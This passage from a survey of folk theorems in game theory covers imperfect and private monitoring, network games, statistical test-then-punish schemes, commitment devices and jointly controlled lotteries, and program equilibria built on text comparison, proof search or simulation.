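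*Stochastic Games with Hidden States* (Yamamoto, 2014) studies games with changing states in which players see each other's actions but have only noisy public information about the state. It gives a condition under which patient players' feasible and individually rational payoffs don't depend on their initial beliefs about the state, and proves a folk theorem with public randomisation. *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon* (Marlats, 2015) covers games with changing states and a known last round. Besides conditions like Dutta's, its theorem requires an equilibrium payoff combination that is possible from every state and, for each player, another that gives that player less, so that players can threaten each other at the end, as in ordinary finite games.

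### Signals that everyone sees

Suppose now that the stage game stays the same, but the players can't see each other's actions. They see only a public signal whose probabilities depend on those actions. For example, two partners work on a project each month, and a partner who shirks saves effort worth 1. The signal is the quality of the result:

| | Good | Late | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
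| **Only player 1 shirks** | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| **Only player 2 shirks** | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

First suppose the partners can see only whether the result is good or bad. Shirking raises the probability of a bad result by 0.3, so to deter shirking, a bad result has to reduce each partner's future payoffs by at least 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The partners can't tell who shirked, so both have to lose this amount. Even when both work, the result is bad 10% of the time, so each partner loses about 0.33 per month on average. More patience doesn't reduce this loss. Fudenberg and Maskin mention an example by Radner, Myerson and Maskin of a two-player game with unobserved actions in which the equilibrium payoffs for δ close to 1 likewise differ from those without discounting.

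If the partners can tell late results from faulty ones, they can avoid the loss. After a late result, player 1's future payoff falls by 3.33 and player 2's rises by 3.33. After a faulty result, player 1's rises and player 2's falls by the same amount. With these transfers, a partner who shirks loses as much as they gain. When both work, late and faulty results are equally likely, so the transfers cancel out on average and the partners lose nothing.

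Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin turned these requirements into general conditions in 1994. Suppose the other players' behavior is fixed, and each row of a table gives the signal probabilities for one of player i's actions. The actions have *individual full rank* if no row is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. Any deviation by player i, pure or mixed, then changes the signal probabilities. When the rows for players i and j are combined in one table, some mixture of i's rows always equals a mixture of j's rows, because both give the signal probabilities when everyone conforms. The actions have *pairwise full rank* if this is the only such relation, so that the table's rank is the number of i's actions plus the number of j's actions minus 1. Deviations by i then affect the signal probabilities differently from deviations by j.

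When each player has two actions, pairwise full rank requires rank 3, so two signals are never enough. The table with three results has rank 3.

Under the 1994 theorem, patient players can get every feasible payoff above the minimax values, except possibly some on the edge of the set, if the set has full dimension and the signals meet the two conditions. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's version requires individual full rank at every combination of pure actions, but requires pairwise full rank at only one combination, possibly mixed, for each pair of players. Almost all signal probabilities satisfy both conditions if there are enough different signals.

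In the equilibria this theorem constructs, players base their actions only on the public signals. Punishers therefore have no shared secret, so the lower limit on a player's payoff is the independent minimax value.

The lower limit on payoffs is higher if the incentives have to be robust. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, let players receive private signals and report them publicly. They require any deviation that changes anything to lower the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. This rules out mixing, because players who mix are indifferent between the actions they mix, so nobody's payoff can fall below the minimax value for pure punishments. In Xu's game with rows U, M and D, that raises the row player's limit from 0 to 1.

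### Signals that only one player sees

The difficulty grows when each player sees a private signal. A player who receives a bad signal doesn't know whether the others have seen anything suspicious, so the players may disagree about whether a punishment has begun. Several folk theorems avoid this problem by assuming that players can announce what they have seen, or that the private signals are almost perfect.

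Takuo Sugaya proved a folk theorem in 2022 that requires neither assumption, provided that each player has enough different signals. In the proof, the players collect evidence over long review phases and then use their actions as a code to tell each other their conclusions. The proof shows that equilibria exist, but the strategies are far too complicated to serve as practical advice.

Private signals can also change the minimax bound. In the game where two opponents try to match player 1's number, they can hold player 1's payoff to 1/2 instead of 3/4 if they share a coin flip that player 1 can't see. Gossner and Hörner (2010) determine when signals about past actions can serve as such a coin flip in *When is the lowest equilibrium payoff in a repeated game*.

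In an example from their 2006 working paper, player 1 perfectly observes the opponents' actions. The two opponents also see each other's actions, but their signal about player 1 is pure noise, showing 1 or 2 with equal probability whatever player 1 did. Both opponents receive the same signal, so they can both pick that number in the next round. Player 1 doesn't know the signal and averages a payoff of 1/2.

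Almost perfect information doesn't prevent this either. In another example, everyone's signal about the others' actions is correct with probability at least 1 − ε, but the opponents' signals are also randomly coloured red or blue, and both opponents always see the same colour. The colour conveys nothing about anyone's actions, but player 1 can't see it, so the opponents can use it to coordinate secretly and hold player 1 to about 1/2. With almost perfect signals, the lowest payoff that the opponents can impose may therefore be well below the minimax value for perfect observation.

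Even a public signal can let players 2 and 3 share a secret that player 1 doesn't know. Suppose everyone sees only whether players 2 and 3 picked the same number, and nobody sees payoffs along the way. Players 2 and 3 each pick by tossing a private coin until the signal shows a match. Each then knows the other's number from their own, but player 1 doesn't know it. They can repeat that number forever, while player 1 keeps seeing "match", never learns the number, and averages 1/2 from then on.

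Gossner and Hörner use a less effective plan, in which the opponents toss new coins in every odd round and repeat a matching number only in the next round. They report an average that corresponds to 5/8 for player 1, but this covers only the even rounds. The average over all rounds is (3/4 + 5/8)/2 = 11/16. Both figures are below 3/4, so the example still works.

### When the punishers have no secret

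Player 1 can still get at least the independent minimax value if the opponents' signals are independent given what player 1 knows. Gossner and Hörner found a weaker condition. It is enough that player 1 can make the signals independent by deliberately blurring their own information.

In their example, player 1 receives one of two equally likely signals, and each opponent receives a signal that is either 1 or 2. The opponents' signals have these probabilities:

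| Player 1's information | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First signal** | 2/9 | 0 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| **Second signal** | 2/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 2/9 |
| **Blurred: "probably the first"** | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |

Given either of player 1's true signals, the opponents' signals aren't independent, because P(1, 1)P(2, 2) differs from P(1, 2)P(2, 1). But player 1 can blur the true signal with a random device that keeps it with probability 4/5 and swaps it with probability 1/5, and then remember only the result. Given the blurred signal, both products are 4/81, so the opponents' signals are independent. Player 1 can therefore get at least the independent minimax value by best-responding to the blurred information, whatever the payoffs. Since player 1 can always ignore the extra information in the true signal, the opponents can't push player 1 below this value in the unblurred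 case either.

Gossner and Hörner prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient in a one-shot game where players receive signals before they act. If no blurring makes the opponents' signals independent, then for some payoffs the opponents can hold player 1 below the independent minimax value. In repeated games, they prove that the opponents cannot do this if the condition holds after every combination of mixed actions.

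Even a tiny amount of shared information per round can still hurt player 1 if it accumulates. Suppose that in each round both opponents, but not player 1, see a light that comes on with a very small probability. They wait for many rounds, then pick 1 in every later round if the light has come on more often than expected, and 2 otherwise. The two cases are about equally likely, so this works like a nearly fair coin flip that player 1 can't see. The waiting period matters little to patient opponents, so they can hold player 1 to about 1/2 however rarely the light comes on.

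This plan depends on player 1 seeing nothing. If player 1's signals are informative enough about the opponents' actions, player 1 soon notices which number they have settled on. Gossner and Hörner show that in this case, for every discount factor, player 1's lowest payoff is close to the independent minimax value whenever the opponents' signals are close to independent.

### News that travels through a network

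In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studies players on a network who see their neighbours' actions exactly but not those of anyone else. Players can also send free messages to any group of their neighbours, all of whom receive the same message.

Suppose three players stand in a line, with player 2 in the middle. If player 1 breaks the agreement, only player 2 sees it and can tell player 3. Player 3 then has to decide whether player 1 deviated or player 2 is lying. If player 3 always believes such reports, player 2 can have an innocent player punished, and if player 3 never believes them, player 1 can deviate safely. The problem disappears if the news can also reach player 3 by a route that avoids player 2. A network is *2-connected* if it stays connected after the removal of any one player, as a circle does but a line of three does not.

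Benso proves that patient players can sustain every feasible payoff above the minimax values if the network is 2-connected. The proof assumes that the set of these payoffs has full dimension and that at most one player deviates in any round. Marie Laclau had already proved the result for four players. Renault and Tomala had shown that the folk theorem can fail in any other network, so 2-connectedness is necessary and sufficient.

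The main difficulty is stopping a liar from spreading false news. In Benso's protocol, each message includes a random number that works as a key, and only the sender's neighbours see it. If a neighbour knows that the message is false, that neighbour sends the key around the network in the opposite direction. A player who receives a report about a deviation checks whether a matching key has arrived from elsewhere. If it has, the report is false. A player believes a report only after receiving it many times without such a warning.

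If the longest circle in the network has n players, everyone knows about a deviation after at most 1 + (n − 3)(2n − 3) rounds, or 120 rounds for a circle of ten. The others then minimax the deviator for a while and reward those who took part. The delay gives the deviator some rounds without punishment, but these hardly matter to patient players.

Benso uses the independent minimax value, although the model lets players share secrets. Two neighbours can privately send each other a random number and use it to correlate their actions against a third player. By Gossner and Hörner's reasoning, they may then be able to hold that player below the independent minimax value. Patient players can sustain the payoffs the theorem describes, but there may also be equilibria with lower payoffs.

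### Punishing on statistical evidence

When an agreement calls for a mixture, a player who sees only actions can't be sure that the others are keeping to it. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) propose that players follow the agreed mixtures until a statistical test rejects, for at least one player, the hypothesis that the player is doing so, after which everyone plays a stage-game equilibrium for ever. Auditors and anti-doping agencies similarly impose sanctions when the data would be too unlikely if the firm or athlete were honest.

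One of the two proposed tests runs continuously. In each round, the players estimate how often a given player has used the action they just saw that player take, and divide this estimate by the action's agreed probability. They multiply these ratios over all rounds so far. If the player is honest, the product is unlikely ever to become large. With N players, punishing any player whose product reaches N/γ keeps the probability of a false punishment at or below γ over the whole infinite game.

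For example, suppose two players have agreed to choose between two actions by tossing fair coins, and γ is 1%. If one of them always picks the same action, the product after n rounds is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), which passes the threshold of 200 in round 12. Smaller deviations take longer to detect, and some may escape detection, but Capitaine and colleagues prove that deviations too small for the test to detect bring little gain.

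This guarantee covers only deviators who use the same mixture in every round. A cleverer player could first build up a record of honest play and then exploit it. The strategies also form only an approximate Nash equilibrium, not a subgame-perfect one.

The other test divides the game into blocks. After each block, the players compare how often everyone used each action with the agreed probabilities, then restart the count, so a good record doesn't protect anyone in later blocks. This test works against every kind of deviation, and it gives an approximate version of subgame-perfect equilibrium that ignores some very unlikely histories. But every block carries a small risk of a false alarm. If the players really mix and the test isn't too lenient, they will eventually punish an innocent player with probability 1. On average this happens so late that it hardly affects their discounted payoffs.

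The method is much simpler than Sugaya's, but the guarantee for blocks requires extremely patient players. With two players, two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the proof requires blocks of about 1.1 million rounds to limit the gain from deviating to 0.1. The discount factor must then be at least about 0.999999994. The proof uses loose bounds, so shorter blocks may well work in practice.

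The theorems of Capitaine and colleagues cover agreed payoffs that come from independent mixtures and give each player at least as much as the stage-game equilibrium used as the punishment. This is narrower than their description of the result, which refers to any feasible and individually rational payoffs. As in Friedman's theorem, the lower limit is an equilibrium payoff, not the minimax value. Capitaine and colleagues chose this milder punishment for simplicity.

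## One-shot games with conditional commitments

In a repeated game, players punish a deviation in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, but each player can still make a commitment that depends on the other's commitment. A player who deviates then changes what the opponent does in the same round, so a folk theorem can hold without repetition.

Shops make conditional commitments when they promise to match any competitor's price. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) cites work from 1986 in which such promises make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. Undercutting a rival wins no customers if the rival automatically matches the lower price.

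### Commitments that go in circles

Some conditional commitments have no consistent outcome, and others have more than one. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, so no pair of prices satisfies both promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players commit to matching the opponent's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and the commitments don't determine which occurs. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent.

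Nigel Howard avoided these circles in 1971 with a hierarchy of rules he called metagames. At the bottom level, a player picks an action. One level up, a player picks a rule for responding to the opponent's action, such as "match it". At the next level, a player picks a rule for responding to the opponent's rule, such as "cooperate if the opponent matches, otherwise defect". If the row player uses this last rule and the column player matches, both cooperate and neither can gain by changing rules. A row player who defects against a matcher gets 1 instead of 3, and a column player who stops matching faces defection and gets at most 1.

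Each rule refers only to rules on the level below, so the outcome is always clear. But the prisoner's dilemma already has 16 rules of the last kind, and the number grows very rapidly on higher levels. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this complexity is why Howard's model found few applications.

One solution is to let a commitment depend on the opponent's commitment instead of the opponent's action. A shop's advert then consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

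### Commitment devices

In this model, two players simultaneously choose one *commitment device* each from a fixed list. When the devices are d₁ and d₂, the response functions R₁(d₁, d₂) and R₂(d₁, d₂) give the actions of players 1 and 2, respectively. Each pair of devices leads to exactly one outcome, so choosing devices is an ordinary game with its own Nash equilibria.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer never gives a spouse a lower payoff than any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, and if both hire one, they cooperate.

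Each spouse can also choose an action without using a lawyer. Kalai and colleagues call a list of devices *voluntary* if each player can opt out and choose any action directly, and if the opponent's device cannot react to the action chosen. A player who opts out faces a fixed mixture of the opponent's actions and can best-respond to it. So in every equilibrium of a two-player game with voluntary devices, each player gets at least their minimax value, as in a repeated game.

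### A lottery that neither player controls

The lawyers' case is easy because a single pair of actions gives both spouses what they want, and each can punish the other with a single action. Kalai and colleagues use the following game to show what happens otherwise. The row player is a trend setter, who wants to differ from the copier:

| | Style A | Style B | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
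| **Style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can hold the other to 2 by mixing the two styles equally, and no mixture holds the other lower, so both minimax values are 2. The players would like 5 each, which they could get if a fair coin decided who relinquishes. In a repeated game they could take turns relinquishing. Here they play only once, and a shared coin alone would not help, because a player who lost the toss would rather fight and get at least 1 than relinquish and get 0.

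The punishment is also hard to implement, because it requires a random choice between the styles and each device produces a single action. The trend setter could choose at random between a device that punishes with A and one that punishes with B. But if the copier's device could read which one it was facing, it could match that style, and the copier would get 3.

The proof of the folk theorem solves both problems with one list of devices. A player's device has three parts:

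1. a *plan*, which is the name of a correlated strategy,
2. a number between 0 and 1,
3. a fallback action.

If both players name the same plan, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the random draw that selects an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, or if either player opts out, both play their fallback actions. No device on the list can react to the opponent's fallback action in any other way.

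Suppose the players plan that the copier will relinquish if the draw is below 1/2 and the trend setter will otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the draw is 0.3, so the copier relinquishes and the payoffs are 10 and 0.

This is a *jointly controlled lottery*. If one player submits a uniformly random number, the draw is uniformly random whatever number the other submits, because adding a constant and dropping the whole part only shifts the numbers around a circle. Neither player can bias the result alone, and each has an expected payoff of 5.

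In equilibrium, both players name the agreed plan, draw their numbers uniformly, and draw their fallback actions from the mixture that minimaxes the opponent. Submitting a different number doesn't change the odds, and changing the fallback action has no effect as long as the plans match. A player who names a different plan or opts out faces the opponent's minimax mixture, which yields at most 2. So no player can gain by deviating.

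The same kind of list works for any finite two-player game and supports every feasible payoff combination that gives each player at least their minimax value. The players do not have to be patient, because a deviator never gets a round of gains before the punishment starts. The punishment need not be in the punisher's interest either, since the device carries it out automatically.

The list contains infinitely many devices, but a finite list is enough if the players accept plans whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. When the game's payoffs are rational numbers, a finite list can exactly support every individually rational payoff only if those payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the game above, they form a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2).

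Ordinary contracts can include such lotteries. Kalai and colleagues imagine two parents who each want custody of a child. Each signs a contract and submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. The first parent gets custody if the numbers match, and the second does if they differ. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability makes the outcome a fair coin toss, whatever the other parent does. Instead of using envelopes, each parent can openly submit a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can work out which in a reasonable time, but the parent who chose the number can reveal its factors afterwards.

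### Why groups punish with a lottery too

With three or more players, the punishers can also use a jointly controlled lottery. In the matching game where two opponents try to pick the same number as player 1, they can hold player 1 to 1/2 with a hidden coin but only to 3/4 without one. Commitment devices can supply the coin. When player 1 names a different plan, the opponents' devices add the opponents' two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. Both opponents then pick 1 if the result is below 1/2 and 2 otherwise. Player 1's device cannot react to these numbers, so player 1 gets at most 1/2.

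Kalai and colleagues therefore state their result for n players with correlated punishment, and each player's payoff must be at least their correlated minimax value.

### Programs that compare their texts

A computer program can serve as a commitment device if it receives the opponent's program as input. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's code and outputs an action or a mixed strategy. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) named the Nash equilibria of this game *program equilibria*. He drew on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

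In the prisoner's dilemma, a very short program is enough:

- If the opponent's program has the same text as this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

In a prisoner's dilemma where each player submits a program, a player can submit one that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits a different text, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein included a folk theorem for programs in a 1998 book.

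Tennenholtz's theorem covers any finite game with any number of players. The program contains each player's part in the agreed outcome and in the punishment of every other player. It checks the players' program texts in turn. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreement. Otherwise, it plays its part in minimaxing the first player whose text differs. The punishers mix independently, so each player's payoff must be at least their independent minimax value. As with the devices, it can equal that value exactly.

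Tennenholtz says that his programs achieve all feasible and individually rational payoffs, but he uses "feasible" in a narrower sense than usual. It covers only payoffs that the players can produce by mixing independently, and a footnote points out that he does not use the convex hull. In the game with the trend setter and the copier, this makes a big difference. Suppose each player relinquishes with probability p and otherwise chooses either style with equal probability. Each then expects

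2(1 − p)² + 10p(1 − p) = 2 + 6p − 8p².

The best choice is p = 3/8, which gives each player 25/8 (3.125), well below the 5 from the lottery. Kalai and colleagues describe 25/8 as the most that Tennenholtz's programs can give both players equally, which is correct if both relinquish equally often. Each player can get slightly more, about 3.14, if the copier relinquishes about 41% of the time and the trend setter about 33%, and both choose style A otherwise.

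The shortfall arises because each of Tennenholtz's players chooses a program without randomizing. If players could write random numbers into their programs, and the comparison of programs ignored those numbers, they could run a jointly controlled lottery and get 5 each.

### Why identical texts are a fragile condition

Two players who both want to cooperate may easily write slightly different programs, which then defect against each other. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, explains that a single extra space is enough to cause this. It also happens if one program says "if the texts match, cooperate, and otherwise defect" and the other says "if the texts differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate". The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard if they write their programs independently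 or at different times.

Looser checks of the text can be exploited. Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants' programs searched the opponent's code for a phrase that would signal cooperation. Oesterheld remembers an earlier tournament whose winner, he thinks, contained such words and defected anyway.

A more robust approach is to examine what the opponent's program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent cooperates, and defect otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other to do so. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then by this theorem it can also prove P.

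Let P be the statement that two copies of the program cooperate with each other. If P is provable, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so both copies find a proof and cooperate. The argument works for any action, so two programs that defect if they can prove that the opponent defects will both defect. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that the copies still cooperate if they search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length, which makes it possible to run them on a computer.

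Extra spaces no longer matter because they don't affect what anyone can prove. But proving anything about an opponent such as a large neural network may be impossible in practice.

### Simulating the opponent

Running the opponent's program is simpler than proving things about it. One might write a program that runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. Two such programs would run each other forever, however. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gives a simple remedy:

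- With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one, and do what it does.

When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain stops with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations. At ε = 0.01, that is 99 simulations. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

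With the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, a program that always defects meets a cooperator with probability ε and a defector otherwise. It earns

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is at most 3 if ε ≤ 1/2. This condition is necessary for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but it is not sufficient, because a program can also defect only some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability q whenever it runs. Oesterheld's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and because the simulation uses fresh random numbers, the two programs' defections are independent. The deviator's expected payoff works out to

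3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε is above 1/3, a program that defects with a small enough probability q > 0 earns more than 3. At ε = 0.4, for example, a program that always defects earns only 2.6, but one that defects a sixth of the time earns about 3.02. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in this game only if ε ≤ 1/3.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a higher limit of 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Defecting then raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, and the same condition deters both occasional and permanent defection. With a payoff of 5, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so an occasional defector can gain because it usually defects while the opponent is cooperating.

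### A repeated game inside one round

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last action. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round, and simulating the opponent corresponds to looking at the previous round. The chain of simulations continues with probability 1 − ε at each step, so 1 − ε corresponds to the discount factor δ.

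The thresholds also match. With δ = 1 − ε, the condition ε ≤ 1/2 becomes δ ≥ 1/2, the repeated-game threshold with permanent punishment. The stricter condition ε ≤ 1/3 becomes δ ≥ 2/3, the threshold for tit for tat. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which is unprofitable only if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ.

Oesterheld proved in a 2022 note that his program also achieves mutual cooperation with a quite different one, the program that searches for a proof of its opponent's cooperation. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, the proof-based program finds it and cooperates, and Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent, then cooperates too. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable that Oesterheld's program cooperates, and both programs therefore cooperate. The original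 text-comparing program defects against both.

Filan objects that Oesterheld's program cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. Oesterheld agrees that it would be nice to exploit such opponents but doubts that it is always wise. An opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with players who cooperated with the first. A program playing against the first cannot determine whether the game is real or a simulated test. If it is a test, defecting could lead the second to defect in the real game.

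Oesterheld and Filan are interested in these games partly because people may delegate more decisions to AI systems, whose code others could inspect. For example, a charity might publish the program that decides its donations. They note that trading programs already play against each other, but trading is close to a zero-sum game, so the programs' owners have good reason to keep the code secret.

### Simulations with more than two players

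With three players, the obvious extension of Oesterheld's program runs both of the other programs with probability 1 − ε and otherwise runs neither. Each run therefore starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is greater than one, and the simulations may never end. At ε = 0.1, the probability that they end is only 1/9.

Running the program of one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but it may not reveal whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which players 2 and 3 can each benefit everyone or only themselves, and player 1 can punish one of them by transferring some of that player's payoff to the other. If player 1 runs player 2's program and finds that it defects, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

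Cooper and colleagues instead have each program work out which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in before it simulates anything. All the programs receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it plays its opening action. If the count is T > 0, it reconstructs the T earlier rounds by running all the programs, including itself, on copies of the list with the first 1, 2, ..., T numbers removed. It then responds to these rounds as a strategy in a repeated game would.

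For instance, let ε be 0.1 and let the list begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The count is 2, and it falls to 1 if we remove the first number and to 0 if we remove the first two. Every simulation therefore starts closer to the end than the run that called it, so the process stops. The shortened list looks like any other list, so a program cannot behave well in simulations and badly in the real game. Many of the runs are duplicates, so if the programs store the results, the average running time grows only as a power of 1/ε.

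Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for programs that share this list. For small enough ε, the programs can sustain all feasible payoffs that give every player more than their independent minimax value, including payoffs that require correlated strategies. In the game with the trend setter and the copier, the list can determine who relinquishes, so the players can get 5 each. The list doesn't help punishers correlate their actions in secret, because the target's program reads it too.

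A player cannot change a program after submitting it, so the programs need to imitate only a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, not a subgame-perfect one, and full dimensionality is unnecessary. In the game where three players each get 1 if they all pick the same number and 0 otherwise, no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff below 1/4, but an equilibrium in these programs can give each player 0.1.

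### When the programs have no shared random numbers

If each program has its own private list of random numbers, the players lose more than the ability to correlate the agreed outcome. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also defect or hire a lawyer:

- If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets 0. (A lone defector also gets 14.)
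- If at least two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split whatever the third does, and each pirate gets 9.
- A pirate who hires the only lawyer gets 9 if the others cooperate, and they still get 10. If someone defects, a single lawyer has no effect.

Any two pirates can hold the third to a payoff of 9 by both hiring lawyers. Mutual cooperation gives each pirate 10, so it is strictly individually rational. The programs can sustain this cooperation with a shared list but not with private lists.

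Suppose pirate 1's program uses one of its random numbers to defect with probability 3/4. It picks a number late enough in the list that every simulation within a single run gives the same result. When pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1, it uses its own random numbers and finds defection with probability 3/4, independently of what pirate 1 really does. The same is true of pirate 3. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability only 9/16. When pirate 1 defects, the average payoff is 14 − 5 × 9/16, or about 11.19. When pirate 1 cooperates, it is 10 − 9/16, or about 9.44. Overall, pirate 1 earns

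3/4 × 11.1875 + 1/4 × 9.4375 = 10.75,

which is more than 10. If the other two respond to defection by defecting, pirate 1 earns about 10.66, so that punishment fails as well.

The difficulty disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. Only the overall frequency of punishment then matters, not whether it happens at the same time as the defection. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with private lists can sustain all strictly individually rational payoffs that the players can produce by mixing independently. The prisoner's dilemma has this property when a lone defector gets 4 but not when a lone defector gets 5, which is why occasional defection was a separate problem in the version with 5.

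Taking several samples of an opponent's behavior can also help. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can keep everything or return $4. Player 2's program always returns $4 in the proposed equilibrium, while player 1's program runs it first and sends the money only if it behaves fairly. If player 1's program runs it just once, a program that is greedy with probability q earns player 2

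(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²,

which exceeds 2 when q is small. If player 1 runs it twice and requires fairness both times, the payoff falls to

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never above 2. The second simulation is just enough to make honesty the best policy.

Running more simulations cannot solve the pirates' problem, though. In each run, the depth of a program that only simulates others is the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts. The program can detect a defection at a given depth only if its own depth is greater. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that it defects whenever it reaches depth t. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect at that depth, and to deter that, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with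 probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of t.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that, without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything that comparing texts can. Their proof excludes programs that punish by refusing to halt. The fragile programs have an advantage because they detect a changed text with certainty, while a simulation shows only one sample of what a program that randomizes might do.

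### Revealing private information on conditions

All these results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players who each have some private information, called their type, and can prove their type to others if they choose. Each player's device selects an action and the players to whom it discloses its owner's type. Both choices can depend on the other players' devices.

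Their main example, adapted from work by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, is a territorial dispute. Country 1 offers a division of the territory, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 doesn't. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers less than a strong country 2 will accept, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 2 could prevent the war by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore keeps its strength secret, and both countries suffer the damage of a war.

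With conditional disclosure, country 2 can submit a device that admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is committed to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. More generally, all players submit agreed devices, which disclose everyone's types to each other and then choose the agreed actions for those types. If one player submits a different device, the others disclose their types only among themselves and punish that player, who has to respond without knowing their types.

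DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are then exactly those that are feasible and *interim individually rational*. Payoffs are interim individually rational if, for each player, the others have a single punishment that gives every type of that player no more than the agreement does. The punishment may be correlated and may depend on the punishers' own types, and the punished player knows only their own type when choosing a response. This resembles the correlated minimax value, except that the punishers must use the same strategy whatever the punished player's type, since they may not know it.

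Françoise Forges proved a folk theorem for commitment devices with private information in 2013, but in that model players could only report their types and might lie. The agreed payoffs therefore had to be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type gains by posing as another. In some bargaining problems, this condition excludes every efficient agreement. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, the devices can require proof of a player's type, so the condition is unnecessary and an efficient agreement is always possible.

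Their devices recognize only exact partners, as Tennenholtz's programs do, so they also construct a more robust program based on Oesterheld's. It discloses and cooperates if simulations show that the others do so too. A shared random signal tells all copies when to stop simulating, so the process ends even with more than two players. The result is an approximate equilibrium. If u is the highest payoff in the game, a deviator can gain at most

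u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

which is about 2% of u when ε is 0.01.

Letting others read a program may expose the private information it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate part of the program, or having copies of the programs examine each other inside a secure box. The box would report only the chosen actions and agreed disclosures, and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Players would still need a way to check that the code they inspected is the code that will make the decisions.

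## Computing minimax values and equilibria

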